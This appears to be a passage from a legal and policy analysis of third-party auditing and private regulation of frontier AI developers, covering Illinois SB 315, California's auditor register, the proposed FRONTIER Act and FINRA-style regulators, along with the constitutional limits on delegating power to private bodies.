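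The Emergency Management Agency can also designate a federal law as a substitute for the Illinois requirements, but only if that law requires independent audits at least as demanding as those in Illinois. A developer that opts for the federal rules and then breaks them also violates Illinois law. Akerman points out that the state could therefore enforce federal requirements that federal officials had chosen to ignore.

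### What an adverse report can do

If an auditor finds that a developer has not substantially complied, the developer can still sell its models, owes no fine and need not follow the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general decides whether to sue, and must then prove the violation in court. A favourable report is not binding either, since the act does not stop the attorney general from suing a developer that passed its audit.

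The audit report does have some practical force. Cooley warned companies that an audit could reveal their weaknesses to regulators and become evidence against them. The developer may also lose customers or investors once the report is published. But these effects are much weaker than the enforcement powers that split the federal courts in the horseracing cases. As a state law, the act has to meet the Illinois test, and it identifies whom it regulates, the harm it is meant to prevent and the means of preventing it. No Illinois official has to do anything because of an audit, whereas the city in the street-renaming case had to act. A delegation challenge to SB 315 therefore looks weak.

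How much judgment the auditor exercises depends partly on how the developer words its framework. The act does not require a framework to be good, and unlike SB 1047 it does not ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. If a developer promises to test for biological-weapons knowledge before every release, the auditor can look for the test records. If it promises "appropriate safeguards", the auditor has to decide what was appropriate, and so assesses adequacy as well as compliance. Because breaking a framework can cost a developer millions of dollars, its lawyers have good reason to prefer vague promises.

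Shortly before Pritzker signed the bill, Akerman listed the three constitutional challenges it thought most likely: that the act compels companies to speak, in violation of the First Amendment; that its terms are too vague to give fair notice of what is illegal; and that it burdens interstate commerce by setting rules for models that companies offer nationwide. Delegation was not on the list, and Akerman expected the act to survive all three challenges. Its view on compelled speech relies on courts being lenient when a company must disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A description of a safety test seems to qualify, but a company forced to publish an auditor's opinion that its safeguards were not appropriate would have a decent argument that the opinion is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. The auditor's discretion could therefore cause more trouble under the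 First Amendment than under any rule about delegation.

### Auditing without standards

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The trade association NetChoice argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that none exist for frontier model safety. It said there were no certified auditors or established methods either, so companies would face fines for failing to do something impossible. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) made a similar objection and wanted Illinois to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut were doing. TechNet, a group of technology executives, complained that private actors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. If these groups are right, the first auditors will in effect write the standards themselves.

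Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that there was "a developing robust ecosystem" of auditors, including large international accounting firms. He agreed that federal rules would be better but said that Congress had not acted. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. In a statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats, Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called independent verification "an important step toward the accountability this technology demands". These are reasons to think that auditors will exist by 2028 and that the policy is worth having, but they leave open what an auditor should test and how much evidence is enough.

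NetChoice overstated its case. It attacked a ban on "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a provision on children's emotional distress, neither of which is in the act that passed. Accountants also have general professional standards for checking whether a company met a stated requirement, which cover matters such as independence, evidence and record-keeping. But they lack technical standards, such as how much testing would show that a model cannot help someone build a weapon, and TechNet's complaint is fair on that point. SB 315 does not ask any public body to set those standards, so auditors will set them, and developers will choose among the auditors.

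The Illinois audit is also narrow. An auditor in 2028 could truthfully report that a developer had followed its framework, even if the framework did little to make its models safe. According to the Assembly committee's 2026 analysis, Anthropic proposed in June that the law go further than Illinois does and make developers engage independent evaluators, who would publish their own view of the developer's risk report and of whether its redactions were justified. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators need not depend on the companies they review.

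### California's register of auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire them. AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026. According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone who offers, sells or conducts an audit covered by the act must be registered, and auditors must display their registration number in their advertising.

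A registered auditor must sign a statement that the audit followed the act's rules. Auditors may not take on a client if they have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not seek or accept a job with a client while working on its audit, or punish employees who report wrongdoing. Any member of the public can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. An auditor removed from the register could no longer do covered audits in California. Neither New York City nor Illinois has a comparable sanction. Licensed accountants can qualify for exemptions from some of these rules, and the state accountancy board then investigates complaints against them.

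The final version has looser independence rules than an earlier text, which is preserved in AGORA's *California AB 1405* (2025). The earlier text barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the 12 months before it. Under the final version, an auditor can start discussing a job with the client the day after finishing a report, unless the general rule on conflicting relationships prevents it. Running the register may also be expensive for such a small profession. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version.

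TechNet and CCIA, which complained in Illinois that nobody certified AI auditors or set standards for them, also opposed the 2025 version of AB 1405. In a joint letter with the California Chamber of Commerce, they argued that auditors needed clear professional standards and real consequences for misconduct, but that version mostly told auditors to follow industry practice. The final law has stronger sanctions, but the digest still does not mention any technical standards that the agency must write.

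A companion bill, SB 813, was supposed to supply them. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in July 2026 would have created a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to write standards for checking compliance with state law and a more demanding set for safety. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The legislature passed SB 813 later that year. According to a news report on the California Senate website, the version that passed directs the Government Operations Agency to qualify and regulate "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would assess the risks of AI models. Developers would not be required to use one.

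## Federal proposals for licensed verifiers and a private AI regulator, 2025 to 2026

Illinois does not license auditors and lets a developer hire any competent one. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that the government instead license several private regulators and hold them responsible for achieving an outcome it chooses, such as a limit on accidents. Each AI company would have to buy supervision from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete on price and method, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose clients missed the target.

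Competition among private regulators could produce better methods or more leniency, and the threat of losing their licenses is meant to prevent leniency. That threat works best when failures are frequent enough to count. If the aim is to prevent a disaster that might happen once in fifty years, the government can learn very little from a decade without one about which regulators are effective.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes letting developers opt in to certification by a government-authorised private body. In return, they would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A developer that failed certification would be no worse off than one that never applied, but the certificate would also affect people who never agreed to the scheme. For example, someone harmed by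 a cyberattack could lose a claim against the developer because a private body had approved the developer's safeguards.

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill of this kind, offering certified developers legal protection in injury and property-damage suits. In September 2026, Newsom signed a much-revised version that provides for state-designated verifiers. Virginia commissioned a study of independent verification, with a report due on 1 November 2026. A Minnesota bill would have the state license verifiers.

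### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would create a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment, but only the biggest companies would have to undergo the assessment.

A "large" frontier developer is one that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It would have to publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and hire a third party to audit its compliance every year. Much of the wording matches the Illinois law, and the developer again chooses and pays the auditor. But an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not make its audit easy by promising very little. The Under Secretary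 would probably also see the full audit report. Under one clause, officials can request only the redacted version, but another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact.

A "very large" developer is one that had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. Such a developer would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to assess whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

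It is unusual to ask a safety assessor to weigh a model's benefits against its expected harm. Suppose a model's anticipated benefits are worth $100 billion and a disaster would do $5 trillion of damage. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $150 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability that finely, and the bill does not specify how to value lives or whose benefits count. The IVO would therefore have far more discretion than an Illinois auditor, who checks whether a company has kept its own promises.

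To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan listing its proposed benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep its methods current. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on finding any of the following:

1. The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
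2. The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
3. A change compromises its independence.
4. Models it verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation.
5. New technology makes its methods obsolete.
6. It breaks its other duties under the bill.

An IVO can avoid the fourth ground by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to carry out the fix was to blame. This gives the IVO a good reason to report problems, one that New York's and Illinois's auditors mostly lack.

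IVOs would, however, have a financial incentive to please the developers they assess. A developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay it, though the section on IVOs has no clause on who pays. The bill's explicit ban on fees that depend on the result covers only compliance auditors. The Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules, which could close this gap. The small number of customers would be harder to fix. An IVO must be independent of the AI industry, yet only a handful of AI companies would have to buy its assessments, so losing one client could be ruinous. The bill's drafters evidently worried about this, because the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the IVO market and threats to its independence.

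### From an assessment to a government order

At least every six months, an IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, identifying deficiencies and recommending corrective actions. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do in response, and the IVO would have another seven to give an opinion on whether that was enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer would have to send the government that opinion and a summary of the findings, and publish a redacted copy of the report. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report that within seven days.

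The bill has a procedure for disputes over redactions but none for a developer to contest the IVO's finding. But the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding, much as independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat.

An IVO could refer violations to the US Attorney General and to state attorneys general who had opted in. The attorneys general could sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation per day if, for example, it failed to retain an IVO, denied it access or did not answer its report. The FRONTIER Act would also forbid IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its penalty clause covers only developers, so an IVO mainly risks its licence. If a catastrophe happened despite verification, the bill would protect IVOs from lawsuits, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical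 injury. Ball had proposed protecting developers instead.

If an IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and the developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

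### Applying the subordination test

The IVO's plan is the easiest of the three steps to defend because it has no effect until the Under Secretary approves it. Updates are a possible weakness. The plan must include a method for keeping benchmarks current, but the bill does not clearly require new approval when an IVO uses that method to replace a benchmark. If companies had to meet the new benchmark, the IVO would be making a rule that no official had approved. The Under Secretary could fix this by requiring approval for any material change.

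The IVO's finding on a particular company does not need advance approval as long as it remains advice. An adverse finding would not stop sales or impose a fine, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to make a separate finding before issuing an emergency order. The IVO's role is therefore much closer to that of the telephone-subsidy company in *Consumers' Research* than to that of the horseracing Authority. The developer would still have to respond to the report and publish it before any official had reviewed it, and publication could harm its business. But those duties come from the statute and apply to favourable reports too. The IVO's right to demand records is slightly more open to challenge, since the Fifth Circuit regards compulsory investigation as executive work. However, the IVO could not punish a refusal itself and would need a government lawyer to sue.

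The bill does not make clear whether developers must take the corrective action their IVOs propose. Under the section on reports, IVOs "recommend" corrective action, and the penalty clause does not punish a developer merely for rejecting a recommendation. Yet the licensing section requires each applicant to have a procedure for "prescribing" corrective action, and requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license." That phrase may refer only to an IVO's own failings. If it means that developers must obey their IVOs, an agency should approve each instruction before it becomes binding. An appeal afterwards might satisfy the Sixth Circuit but probably not the Fifth. The Under Secretary could require prior approval in the rules, because the bill leaves those rules to the agency, whereas Congress itself gave the horseracing Authority its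 enforcement powers.

### What would happen to state audit laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states and cities from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning third-party audits, transparency or incident reports related to catastrophic risk. This would probably displace the audits in Illinois's SB 315, although developers and states could argue over whether an obligation already in force is "new". New York City's law would survive because it regulates employers and does not concern catastrophic risk. California's AB 1405 would probably survive too because it regulates auditors. An earlier draft would have overridden more state law, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override in the introduced bill has no end date.

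In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Obernolte's office, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors argued that a single national standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules. Six members from both parties sponsored the bill. It was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

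### A FINRA for AI

Other proposals would give a private body power to write and enforce rules. They are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), which means that its members help govern it and its rules bind them with the force of law. Most brokers cannot do business without joining.

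The idea of a private AI regulator became popular in mid-2026, after the government used export controls to make Anthropic disable its newest models. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, with a board of independent technical experts. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The regulator's funding and the SEC's exact role were still unclear, according to Bloomberg's article in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*.

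Mark Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the most detailed design for a private AI regulator, which would be a self-regulatory organization (SRO). Every developer with a model trained using 10^26 or more operations would have to follow the SRO's rules. A federal supervisor, built from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would approve every rule and could write its own if the SRO failed to act. The SRO's staff would audit developers and test models, and models would have to pass these tests before release. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the SRO, so no developer could threaten to withhold its fee. The FRONTIER Act has no equally good safeguard against developers using payment to influence their auditors.

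A body that can keep a model off the market holds the fourth degree of power, and one that fines its members holds the fifth. *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024) shows the legal risk of giving a private body such power. FINRA had begun an expedited proceeding to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, and the expulsion could have taken effect before the SEC considered whether it was justified. Alpine might then have gone out of business before the SEC ruled. At an early stage of the case, the federal appeals court in Washington found that expelling Alpine without prior SEC review probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine. The court let FINRA continue the proceeding but blocked it from expelling Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

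The same reasoning applies to a private test that a model must pass before release. If the SRO fails a model and the developer wins an appeal six months later, competitors may already have overtaken the model. Thomas would let developers appeal to the SRO's board, then the supervisor, then a federal court, and would let the supervisor enforce the rules alongside the SRO. He expects the supervisor to handle suspensions of released models and large fines, mainly because it would need to save its limited resources for major violations. These provisions don't ensure that an official decides whether to refuse a release before the refusal takes effect. The design needs a rule that makes the SRO's test result a recommendation and requires the supervisor to confirm any refusal, ideally within a few days.

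### Does supervision defeat the purpose?

Kevin Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, argues that such fixes undermine the reason for having a private body. Congress gave securities exchanges wide freedom to govern themselves in 1934. SEC chairman William O. Douglas described the government's power as a shotgun kept behind the door. Self-regulation fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. Frazier expects a private AI regulator to follow the same path, needing more approvals and appeals as it gains power until it is about as slow as an agency.

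Frazier would therefore divide the work between private evaluators and agencies. Evaluators would specialise in areas such as cybersecurity or biology, each supervised by an agency that already has expertise in the field, while CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them. The evaluators could test, audit and develop methods with little interference. An agency would make any decision to compel disclosure, punish a company or block a model, or would promptly review it before it took effect. This division fits the case law well because it reserves the slow procedures for decisions that coerce someone. But a frontier model can write malware and answer questions about biological viruses, so its developer might have to satisfy several evaluators with conflicting demands. Frazier acknowledges another risk, that developers will look for the most lenient evaluator.

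Thomas partly answers the argument about speed. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency industry funding and faster procedures, but thinks it never would. Good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year, more than the government pays its civil servants. A private body could therefore be worth having because it could hire them, even if supervision made it no faster than an agency. That is a decent reason to hire private experts, but not to let them impose penalties. In a 2026 article for the Roosevelt Institute, Graham Steele similarly concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory organizations (SROs) can fill a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

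### Who appoints the regulators?

*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026), by Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that FINRA violates the Appointments Clause and that a copy for AI would too. The clause requires the President to appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, and lets Congress leave the appointment of junior ones to the President alone, the courts or heads of departments. FINRA's staff examine brokers and enforce federal securities law, but nobody appointed them in any of these ways. Extra review would not satisfy Morgan, because his objection is to how the staff are appointed. The foundation has also filed a brief challenging FINRA's constitutionality.

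The argument depends on treating FINRA's staff as federal officers, although FINRA is legally a private corporation. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim about the horseracing Authority. The *Alpine* court did not settle the question for FINRA.

Under Thomas's plan, independent members of the board would outnumber industry members. The federal supervisor could veto candidates but not choose them, and only the board could remove its members. Thomas wants this because the President can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies, and a private board would be outside the President's control. Morgan objects to insulating the board from the President.

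Giving the government more control over the board would help show that the private body is subordinate to the government, since the FCC appointed the private company's board in *Consumers' Research*. But it could also strengthen the Appointments Clause claim. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for free-speech purposes, partly because the government permanently controlled most of its board seats. The safer course is to leave the board private and remove its power to make binding decisions. The FRONTIER Act mostly does this with IVOs, and Frazier's split would do it for an SRO.

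Thomas accepts that only Congress can make membership compulsory and the SRO's rules binding. He suggests that, until Congress acts, the President use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. CAISI would approve the group's testing guidelines, and federal agencies could refuse to buy from companies that ignored them. A voluntary group would raise fewer constitutional problems, but a developer could leave it after a bad result. The administration circulated a draft executive order calling for an AI SRO, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.
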